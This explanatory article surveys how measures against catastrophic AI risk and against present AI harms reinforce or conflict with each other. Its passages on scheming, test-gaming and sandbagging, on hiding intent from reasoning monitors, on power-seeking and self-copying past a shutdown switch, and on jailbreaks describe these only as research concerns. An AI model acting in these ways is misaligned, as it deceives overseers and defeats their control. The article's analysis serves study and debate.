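# Synergies and conflicts between measures against catastrophic AI risk and measures against present AI harms

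## Two kinds of AI harm and the measures against them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already harm people. Criminals use them for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues document in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce. Many researchers and governments also fear catastrophic harm from more capable systems, which could help someone kill a great many people or end up outside anyone's control. A measure against one kind of harm may also reduce the other, or may make it worse.

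Catastrophic-risk mitigation is any measure meant to make mass-casualty misuse of AI, or loss of human control over it, less likely or less severe. The threshold for a catastrophe is a matter of convention. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, sets the threshold at one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's mitigation measures include requiring certain developers to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents to it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53*. Testing before release is another such measure. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that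 their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards.

Present-harm mitigation is any measure meant to reduce harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, privacy loss, fraud, abuse and harm to users. An audit for discrimination, for example, can compare how often a hospital's algorithm refers Black and white patients who are equally ill. Differential privacy adds a calculated amount of random noise during training so the finished model reveals very little about any one person in the data. A right of appeal lets someone turned down by an automated system take the case to a human.

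The word "present" describes when a harm happens, not how large it is. SB 53 counts single incidents, so harm that reaches millions of people a little at a time never meets its threshold, whatever the total. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, object to separating harms this way. Documented, cumulative harm to Black communities in health care, hiring and speech recognition gets labeled "bias", and they argue that the label depends on who is harmed and has little to do with severity. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes dropping the older terms "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts now think the dangerous capabilities are only years away.

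Some types of harm can be either present or catastrophic. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a small firm is a present harm, but the same technique used against a power grid could cause a catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) avoids this problem by sorting risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, so scams and biological weapons both count as malicious use. However, its 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition covered.

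### Where the measures apply

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from summarising a contract to writing software. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then makes it follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises the rest. Afterwards they build the model into a product, often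 with a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers, and monitor how people use it.

Developers can apply measures at any of these points. They can filter the pre-training data, train the model to refuse certain requests in post-training, add a filter to the product or monitor its use. Measures against the two kinds of harm therefore often act on the same model weights or the same stream of user messages, so one can unintentionally affect the other.

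Many AI harms don't involve frontier models, though. The health algorithm that referred too few Black patients, one of the best-known cases of algorithmic discrimination, was built for one narrow task. A rule that binds only frontier developers doesn't protect patients from systems like that.

### Two research fields

The field of AI safety began with a focus on severe risks from capable systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would follow if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned that worry into an engineering agenda. Its five problems included reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training objective without doing what its designers wanted,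 and how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, has heavily influenced the field and treats preventing human extinction as a moral priority. Typical methods are benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings).

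AI ethics developed around concerns about fairness, accountability and harm to people. It draws on applied ethics and on science and technology studies, and it gained momentum when researchers began to document harm from systems already in use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The field's two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), began the same year. Researchers in the field audit deployed systems, interview the people affected and involve them in design. They tend to attribute failures to institutions and their history as well as to code, so their remedies include regulation and legal accountability as well as technical fixes.

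AI safety and AI ethics became established fields from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to adopt AI, though *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces them back to older work in technology ethics and safety engineering. The two fields still differ in what they accept as evidence. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 based on their titles and abstracts, and found 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

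| Share of papers using | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The figures depend on a narrow definition of safety and on what the abstracts mention. Even so, safety and ethics papers differ widely in how often they use evidence from people and from deployed systems. Most ethics papers, like nearly all safety papers, rely on automated scores, so the usual division of the two fields into engineers and social scientists is too simple.

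AI ethics and AI safety share many researchers and problems. In the set of papers that Roytburg and Miller assembled, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, although most collaborations stayed within one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) read 3,555 papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* and found that both fields were concerned with interpretability, governance, data transparency and malicious use. But researchers in the two fields often have different aims when they work on the same topic. AI ethics researchers ask whether an explanation helps the person affected by an automated decision, while AI safety researchers more often study a model's internal workings to predict and control its behavior. On open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ethics papers stress accountability, while safety papers stress misuse.

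In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reject the boundary altogether. They argue that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety, including work on bias and privacy, and that each project should be judged on its merits. This is a proposal about how to organise research, and one can accept it and still need separate terms for the two kinds of harm. Whether a measure reduces both kinds depends on what it does, not on the field it came from. A researcher in AI ethics, for example, may well devise a measure that makes catastrophe less likely.

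### How two measures can be related

A measure against one kind of harm can stand in five relations to the effort against the other.

| Relation | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy: one measure reduces both kinds of harm | A filter that blocks weapon instructions and also blocks harassment | A fall in each, measured separately |
| Enabling: one measure makes another possible or cheaper | Weapons testers get access to a model, and bias auditors then use the same access | Audits that would not have happened without it |
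| Independence: neither affects the other | A pathogen test on a frontier model, and an audit of a bank's scoring formula | No change in one when the other starts or stops |
| Crowding out: the two draw on the same attention, money or political effort | A regulator moves investigators from discrimination cases to frontier models | Budgets, staff time and caseloads, against a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise |
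| Conflict: a measure that reduces one kind of harm increases the other | A filter that stops dangerous chemistry questions and also blocks one group's harmless ones | A rise in the second harm when the measure is on, with resources held equal |

People often confuse conflict with crowding out because both leave one side worse off. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether more money would solve the problem. If its budget doubled, the regulator in the table could hire more investigators and pursue both sets of cases. The filter would still block the wrong people until someone redesigned it. Crowding out arises from the limited budget of the institution that pays for the measures, so a measure with no technical side effects can still crowd out another.

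The two claims therefore require different studies. To test for conflict, a researcher can run the same system with and without the measure and record what happens to the other harm. To test for crowding out, a researcher has to trace money, staff and political time, and the total available may itself change. Häggström considers two neighbouring fields, A and B, inside a larger field C. If C has a fixed pool of attention, B loses whatever A gains. But attention to A may also persuade people that C as a whole matters, and if enough of the new attention spills over, B ends up with more than it had before. His argument does not show which of these happens, and counting newspaper articles about extinction would not show it either without a count of the coverage ethics work received in the same period.

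### What a claim of synergy needs

A claim of synergy needs evidence of benefit for each kind of harm. A shared label such as "transparency" is not enough, because it can cover different measures. Bengio and colleagues distinguish algorithmic transparency, the degree to which people can know what produced a model's output, from institutional transparency, the degree to which an organisation discloses information such as its training data or safety measures. *California SB 53* (2025), the "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act", concerns institutional transparency. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and to post a report before they release a new frontier model. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program could read both documents and still not know why. The law may help her indirectly, for instance if a published report gives her lawyer useful evidence, but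 a claim of synergy would need evidence of that benefit.

The names of technical measures can be misleading too. Bengio and colleagues note that curating the training data can reduce privacy violations and remove dangerous knowledge. But a filter for names and home addresses is different from a filter for virology protocols, and a developer can run either without the other. They count as a synergy only if the same filter does both jobs, or if building one makes the other easier to build, which would be the enabling relation.

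Evidence that a measure reduces both kinds of harm will usually be more direct for present harms. Researchers can often count wrong referrals, leaked records or victims of fraud. For catastrophes, the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge of risks that depend on future capabilities. A study may show, for example, that attackers extract weapon instructions in fewer of their attempts. That result is a reasonable and useful proxy, as long as nobody reports it as a measured fall in the chance of an attack. It would be unreasonable to reject every synergy because half of the evidence is indirect, but a strong result on one kind of harm can't replace a missing result on the other. The missing result will often be the one about present harm, because so few safety papers study people.

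Claims of conflict need the same support, since they also assert two effects. Suppose a company keeps a log of every conversation with its chatbot for two years, each tied to a customer's account. A user who wants help with a pathogen may know that the model refuses direct questions, so he splits the task into steps that look harmless individually, a tactic that still sometimes works against current safeguards. If the police later suspect him, investigators can use the log to put the steps back together and find the account behind them. Without a log, they have much less evidence. Misuse of open-weight models is similarly hard to trace, because people can run them where nobody is monitoring.

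The same log holds what everyone else typed, including symptoms, debts, quarrels with a spouse, and drafts of a resignation letter. A thief who breaks in gets all of it, and a curious employee might too. This is a conflict rather than crowding out, because the records that make tracing possible are also the records that can leak. A larger budget can buy better security, but it can't change that.

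The log also affects different present harms in different ways. It worsens privacy, but it could help the company catch a fraudster or let an auditor check whether the chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in dialect. Weighing these effects would require knowing how many investigations depended on such logs, how often such logs have leaked, and whom the leaks harmed. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days, far less data can leak in a break-in, but most of the evidence will also be gone if the user spread his questions over six months.

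## The case that the two aims compete

Some people who want to reduce harm from AI think that work on catastrophic risk and work on present harms hinder each other. Critics of warnings about catastrophe believe they divert attention and money from people AI is already hurting. Many who fear catastrophe complain that everyday problems leave too little effort for the danger they think most urgent. Both complaints are about competition for limited resources, but some philosophers also describe direct conflicts that a larger budget wouldn't solve.

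The dispute drew much more public attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. His post had more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026).

### Putting present harms first

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that extinction makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight and overlook immediate threats. This could plausibly happen when a legislator remembers only a few points from a briefing on AI. If one of them is human extinction, it may take the place of a warning against using biased models to decide mortgages.

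Critics saw the two aims compete at the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted in November 2023. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, objected that the summit's idea of safety left out people who had lost state benefits because of an AI system's error and refugees who had lost asylum claims because of bad machine translation. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in a November 2026 interview (Mills 2026, *Wharton's Mollick*) that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that the focus on it was "stealing all the attention" from problems such as AI's effect on jobs.

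In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) worries about the engineers who repair today's unreliable systems. If extinction dominates the discussion, the public may conclude that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and lawmakers may dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. Yet when she and Bálint Gyevnár reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. So if talk of extinction diverted attention, it did so mainly in speeches and headlines rather than in published research, at least up to November 2023, when the review ends.

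Evidence for present harms is also firmer than evidence for extinction risk. Jecker and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They also cite an American court that fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Nobody has statistics on extinction like those insurers have on accidents. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of its probability, but only weak evidence that the probability is low, because an event that ends humanity can't leave a record of past cases.

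Jecker and colleagues add that nuclear weapons and drug-resistant microbes could also threaten humanity, and that halting AI while doing little about them would be inconsistent. Slowing AI would also have drawbacks, since researchers have already used it to find new antibiotics. The comparison supports a proportionate response to AI, though governments could also resolve the inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons.

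Many critics distrust the people who warn of catastrophic AI risk. Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest when leaders of AI companies guide the public debate, because those companies profit from AI. A warning could help a company by advertising its product as powerful, drawing reporters away from the product's current faults, and persuading a government to trust only a few large firms with the technology.

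The blogger Scott Alexander rejects all these explanations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. He also points out that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

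These facts make deliberate deception unlikely, but they don't remove the conflict of interest, because a sincere executive can still favor the description of the danger that suits his firm. Commercial interests can also be a reason to oppose regulation, however. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded a political fund that campaigns against advocates of AI regulation.

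Another complaint is about who gets to speak, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes interviewers who accept industry insiders' predictions with amazement, while critics end up in what the linguist Emily Bender calls the "sceptics box".

Critics worry about the proposed remedies for catastrophic risk as much as the warnings about it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that the greatest risks from a technology have historically come from the people who control it. If a government licensed only a handful of companies to build the strongest models, those companies would gain a great deal of power over everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call concentrated power a crucial factor in the risk that someone will misuse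 AI catastrophically, so the worry extends beyond present harms.

Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, objects to the original purpose of AI safety. In Torres's account, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their allies wanted advanced technology to create a vast future civilisation of "posthuman" beings. They realised that this technology could also destroy the world, but they rejected a ban, which would also have prevented the posthuman future. AI safety became the project of building superintelligence in a way that brings about their utopia. If this history is right, the founders had a reason to want the technology developed safely rather than not at all.

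Torres makes this charge only against the field as its founders conceived it. Ahmed, herself a critic, found that a growing number of newcomers have no connection to these ideas, though they pass through institutions that the ideas shaped. The founders' motives also don't determine whether a particular measure works.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's position

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share some of these complaints but reach a different conclusion. They think the warnings that extinction is close are sincere, mistaken and bad for AI safety. In autumn 2026 they rejected both popular accounts of these warnings, that they are true and that the people making them are lying for profit.

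Narayanan and Kapoor agree that society spends far too little on protection against catastrophe, and their main example is pandemic preparation. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have recommended improvements since 2009, and governments have ignored most of the recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because its specialists don't usually model large, cascading failures. They even think it is worth studying a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet.

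They disagree with AI safety researchers about superintelligence. In their view, AI amplifies risks that already exist. If AI makes it easier to design a pathogen, pandemic defences are a large part of the answer, and training the model to have better goals is a small part. The Breakthrough Journal, whose writers have long been sceptical of environmental doom, makes a similar argument in *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. It accepts that criminals and governments can do terrible damage with AI, and recommends studying each route to disaster instead of debating a single probability.

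Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the warnings backfire rests partly on how public attention works. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing computer technology as the country's most important problem, although many more express concern when asked about AI directly. In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the hack received orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon's later resignation.

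That comparison shows that extinction attracts more coverage than hacking. It doesn't show that extinction took coverage away from hacking, because the hacks had received little even before Coxon resigned.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) favors spending more on catastrophes with a well-understood cause and less on scenarios that require superintelligence. The competition for money is then partly between different catastrophic risks, not only between catastrophic risks and present harms. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that progress in frontier AI will quickly change every harmful system, which is that programs for predicting crime or child maltreatment mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old.

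### Putting catastrophe first

People who put catastrophe first usually start from the expectation that AI will become more capable than humans. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander argues that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last, so one will eventually exceed human intelligence. His argument doesn't require an exact date, but anyone dividing a budget between the two aims would want one.

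If he is right, fixes for present harms may stop working. Developers can train a chatbot to stop insulting people because testers can see the insults. A much more capable system might recognise the test, behave well during it and pursue another goal afterwards. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes the underlying worry that a system with goals people would reject has an incentive to hide them until nobody can interfere. Current safety training gives some grounds for concern, because in experiments cited by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, a tiny amount of further training removed the behaviour that developers had instilled.

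A fix for a present harm can even make dangerous behaviour harder to detect. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of trouble. If a developer penalises offensive or suspicious statements in the reasoning, users see fewer of them, but the model may learn to hide its intent while still acting on it. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI research that raised this problem. It would be a conflict in the strict sense, because the training that cleans up the text also makes monitoring it less useful.

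The usual argument that a capable system with the wrong goals would be very dangerous is instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system would seek them whatever its ultimate goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power may be no more useful for most goals than a moderate amount, and may be harder to get. They reply that seizing power would be easy for a system far superior to humans, and that more power would help it pursue a goal with no limits in time or space. The other objection is that AI may follow a collection of learned habits rather than pursue one goal consistently. They answer that a system able to plan would still recognize that power was useful, and that habits can also lead to power-seeking. They call the argument for instrumental convergence credible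 but not established, and say that settling it would take extensive empirical evidence.

Advocates therefore make the dilution argument, that pursuing both aims together weakens work on existential risk. The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* complains that a lot of effort in AI policy goes to measures that do nothing about this risk. If a bill covers deepfakes, hiring, copyright and superintelligence, its sponsors may trade away the superintelligence provisions to save the rest. An organisation with a broad mandate may likewise spend its time on the cases that arrive every day.

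The failure of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, shows how hard it is to test this, because it fits two opposing explanations. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* recounts that its author advised the drafters to name the threat of extinction openly and to demand stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while the adviser still thought it should have been bolder.

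Some measures against catastrophe have serious drawbacks. Limiting the number of developers reduces competition, secrecy makes outside scrutiny harder, and monitoring users takes away some of their privacy. A person may accept those drawbacks if the measure prevents enough harm. If a strict licensing and monitoring scheme lowered by 1 in 10,000 the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people, it would save 100,000 lives on average. If the true reduction were 1 in 10 million, it would save 100 on average, and users would lose just as much privacy.

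Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differ widely. Prospect reports that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. The benefit of a particular measure is even harder to estimate, because it also depends on whether the measure works.

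According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, early safety advocates worked quietly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. Their fear had some basis, since Bostrom's bestselling book on the dangers of superintelligence helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. But Transformer now argues that the movement should seek much wider support, so even people who share the fear disagree about whether secrecy is still worthwhile.

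### Harm from error and harm from competence

Jha and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the two aims might conflict, because a change that serves one goal of "alignment" can damage another. Researchers use the term for at least three goals: getting a system to do its task reliably, preventing it from worsening social problems, and preventing it from taking control.

Their clearest example distinguishes between harms from incompetence, which occur because a system is bad at something, as when it repeats a falsehood from its training data, and harms from misdirected competence, which occur because it is good at something and its skill serves a bad end. Reducing hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, lowers the harm from incompetence. However, a system with a more accurate picture of the world may also be better at deceiving its overseers, or at deliberately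 doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

In one case that Jecker and colleagues describe, a patient asked GPT-4 about the diabetes drug metformin, and GPT-4 claimed to have a master's degree in public health and personal experience with diabetes in its family. An AI medical adviser that also invented doses could seriously injure someone. Better training would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would also make the adviser more persuasive and more knowledgeable about poisons. The adviser could then do more damage if a criminal or dishonest owner used it, or if it had a hidden objective.

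The total harm depends on how likely such misdirection is. Let E be the harm from errors, D the damage a misdirected adviser would do, and m the probability of misdirection in a given year. The expected harm is E + mD. Competence lowers E and raises D. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the result can change.

| People harmed per year | Before improvement | After improvement |
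|---|---|---|
| By errors (E) | 200 | 50 |
| If the adviser is misdirected (D) | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected total if m is 1 in 1,000 | 202 | 70 |
| Expected total if m is 1 in 100 | 220 | 250 |

The improvement prevents most of the harm at the lower probability, but at the higher one it causes more harm than it prevents, even though the adviser makes only a quarter as many harmful errors.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. "Competence" covers many abilities, and a developer doesn't have to improve all of them. The adviser could look up each dose in an approved drug reference, which would prevent dangerous mistakes without making it much better at deception. Correcting a tendency to give Black and white patients different diagnoses for the same symptoms would also add little dangerous ability. The conflict is more likely when a developer reduces errors by making the whole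 model more capable.

An adviser that can only answer questions has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can order drugs or change medical records. A hospital can therefore reduce D by restricting what the system may do and still benefit from its greater accuracy.

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that such conflicts are rare and that most good measures serve several goals. They agree that this can be true of filtering training data and of outside evaluations, but say they have found no published argument that it holds in general. Their own case is also conceptual, and they leave open how often measures against hallucination increase the abilities a model would need for scheming, and whether models that know more about their own situation become better at hiding what they can do. A researcher could investigate both questions by testing the same model for these abilities before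 and after applying a measure against hallucination.

### Obedience and misuse

A related problem arises when a system does exactly what someone asks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss hypothetical AI that is better than humans at practically every intellectual task. They call such a system aligned if it pursues the wishes of the people who built it or use it, whether or not those wishes are good. A misaligned system might take power for itself, but people with bad intentions might use an aligned one to take power. They call this the alignment dilemma, though they conclude that it is a trade-off rather than a strict dilemma.

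The case rests on how developers train current models, rewarding answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more useful to anyone, including someone who wants to build a weapon. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's restrictions. Developers also have more direct methods, such as representation engineering, which changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to qualities like honesty. The same method can make the model more dishonest.

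The risk therefore depends on who has what kind of access to the model. Any user can attempt a jailbreak. Retraining requires special access from the company or a copy of the weights, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity. When a company publishes the weights, anyone can attempt all three.

There are several replies, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take seriously:

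- **Developers could align AI with everyone's interests.** It would then have no reason to help one group dominate another. This shows that alignment doesn't have to increase misuse, but in practice a person with enough access could retrain the system to serve only himself.
- **A very capable system could refuse to serve bad ends.** If resisting misuse were one of its goals, it would usually succeed. However, customers want assistants that obey them, and many safety researchers want systems that people can correct. A system that people can correct is also one that they can redirect.
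- **Partial alignment might be enough.** A system could be safe enough not to seize power without being controllable enough for a complicated criminal plan. But it could also turn out to be the worst of both, because a single act of misuse might be catastrophic.

They are more optimistic about robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behavior stable under hostile inputs, and about governance measures that could lower both risks. They also acknowledge that they examined only a few techniques and that their conclusion is speculative. The biological evidence they cite is mixed. Two early studies found that access to a language model didn't significantly improve people's plans for an attack, while later company tests found more evidence that models gave useful help. Neither result isolates the effect of alignment training, which would require comparing how much help an attacker gets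 from a base model and from the same model after post-training.

Both outcomes in this trade-off are catastrophic, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a milder version may exist for current systems. A chatbot that becomes better at following instructions can write a clear letter for a pensioner disputing a bill or for a fraudster trying to rob her. So a technique that safety researchers developed to keep AI under human control could increase a present harm, unless the safeguards against fraud improve as well.

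### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone cared equally about both kinds of harm, because each position depends on claims about how AI, politics or the press works. Several of these claims could be true at once. Researchers have begun to use survey experiments to test the claim about distraction, but many of the others need different evidence.

| Factual claim | Position that depends on it | Finding that would weaken it |
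|---|---|---|
| Extinction warnings take attention or money that present harms would otherwise receive | Present harms first | Support for work on present harms stays level or rises as warnings spread |
| Rules against catastrophe strengthen the largest AI companies | Present harms first | Smaller competitors keep their market share after the rules take effect |
| The likeliest AI catastrophes work through existing weaknesses, such as poor pandemic defences | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI systems escape control in ways that better defences wouldn't stop |
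| Fixes that work on today's models will fail on more capable ones | Catastrophe first | Safety training holds up across several generations, even in models that can recognise a test |
| A broad agenda weakens protection against catastrophe | Catastrophe first | Broad laws pass with strong catastrophe provisions where narrow ones fail |
| Reducing a model's errors makes it more capable of deception | Competence argument | Hallucinations fall while scores on tests of deception stay the same |
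| Training a model to follow instructions helps attackers more than safeguards hinder them | Misuse argument | Attackers get no more help from the trained model than from its base model |

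## Proposals for a shared agenda

Some researchers think people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms can work together without settling these disputes. Between 2018 and 2021, these researchers mostly discussed how the two groups should describe their concerns and choose joint projects. Since 2023, they have also drawn up lists of policies that both groups could support.

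### Early attempts to bring the groups together

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described a dispute between "presentists", who wanted to focus on existing AI, and "futurists", who wanted to focus on far more advanced AI. He thought it more useful to distinguish people who develop AI for intellectual reasons from people who care about its effects on society. Baum argued that people in the second group, whether presentist or futurist, could support research on safer designs, back policies that address both near-term and long-term AI, and persuade more AI researchers to care about AI's effects on society.

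Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division a mistake. They argued that people with long-term concerns should care about today's policies and collaborations because these could strongly affect what happens later. For example, a city that hires inspectors for its welfare software now will have experienced staff if it later buys a much more capable system. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also suggested that people who work on privacy or bias could use the other group's forecasts and contingency planning.

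Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree. For example, neither label fits an algorithm already in use that could make a society more unequal for generations.

They also blamed the labels for misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two really disagreed about how important and practical it was to work on the risk today. Researchers who say where they stand on each of the four questions are less likely to argue past each other like this.

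Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined how 29 lines of technical research might help prevent AI from causing human extinction. They thought the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to pose that risk, but that work on those systems could still help. Solutions to present safety problems, such as deaths caused by self-driving cars, might carry over to more powerful systems. Problems of fairness, accountability and transparency mostly don't threaten physical safety now, but they could become matters of survival if AI gains enough influence, just as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public.

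Critch and Krueger warned that a technique that works on present systems but fails on more capable ones could create a false sense of security. Suppose a warehouse relies on a switch to stop any robot that misbehaves. The switch protects the staff for years, so the managers trust it. If they later install a system that can copy itself to another computer, switching off the robot will no longer stop the system, but the managers may not realise this. Critch and Krueger considered predicting which techniques will carry over to be an important research problem in itself. They also discussed possible side effects for each line of research, and admitted that the document would have been almost empty if they had included only research with no side effects.

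### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support the same practical decision and set aside their disagreement about the theory behind it. This suits cases where the practical problem is urgent and the theoretical disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

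Suppose a government proposes requiring companies to check voice-cloning programs for possible misuse before releasing them. Ana supports the rule because fraudsters already steal people's savings by imitating their grandchildren. Ben is less concerned about fraud, but he wants AI companies to get used to checking their products before they build something far more dangerous. Both can vote for the rule without having to persuade each other.

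Stix and Maas suggested four areas for such agreements: how researchers publish work that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities secretly shape what people think and do. On the last, people focused on present harms worry about surveillance and manipulation today, while those focused on catastrophic risk fear that a future generation could use AI to impose its values permanently.

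Stix and Maas also describe weaknesses in this kind of agreement. It can be brittle, because the parties haven't worked out its limits. If companies ask for an exemption for small, cheap voice-cloning programs, Ana will object, since fraudsters use those programs. Ben may not mind. Ana and Ben could also stop talking too early and miss a policy they would both have preferred. Or they could agree only that companies should develop AI "responsibly", which doesn't commit anyone to anything. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome, because it discourages debate about principles without producing a policy. They recommend agreeing on something as specific as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

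### Two lists of policies

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, coordinated the May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year it endorsed three existing proposals aimed at present harms. Its one-page document *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* argues that the proposals would also help prevent large-scale harm from future systems.

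The Center took two of the proposals from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. One would prevent developers of general-purpose AI from using a legal disclaimer to leave all responsibility with the businesses that build on their models. The other would have regulators oversee the whole development process, including the choice of training data. The remaining proposal, from the European Union's draft AI Act, would let a person override a high-risk system's decisions.

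The Center argued that regulating training data could reduce bias and stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it. It said regulation might also prevent goal misspecification, in which developers train a system towards something other than what they want. The Center also hoped that closer oversight of data would slow research on more capable AI. A doctor who wants less biased diagnostic software might support the oversight but oppose the slowdown, because she also wants the software to get better at finding tumours.

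The longer list comes from Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They made six proposals:

- The government should build up its own expertise by paying specialists more, hiring them faster and funding the agencies that oversee AI.
- It should invest in the science of measuring AI, since red-teamers mostly improvise and don't produce results that others can reproduce.
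- Independent auditors should examine AI companies' products and practices. Federal agencies could require certification for some of the AI they buy, and a public body could supervise the auditors, as one already does for the auditors of public companies.
- A public system with government money and investigative powers should track AI incidents, which volunteers currently collect from public reports.
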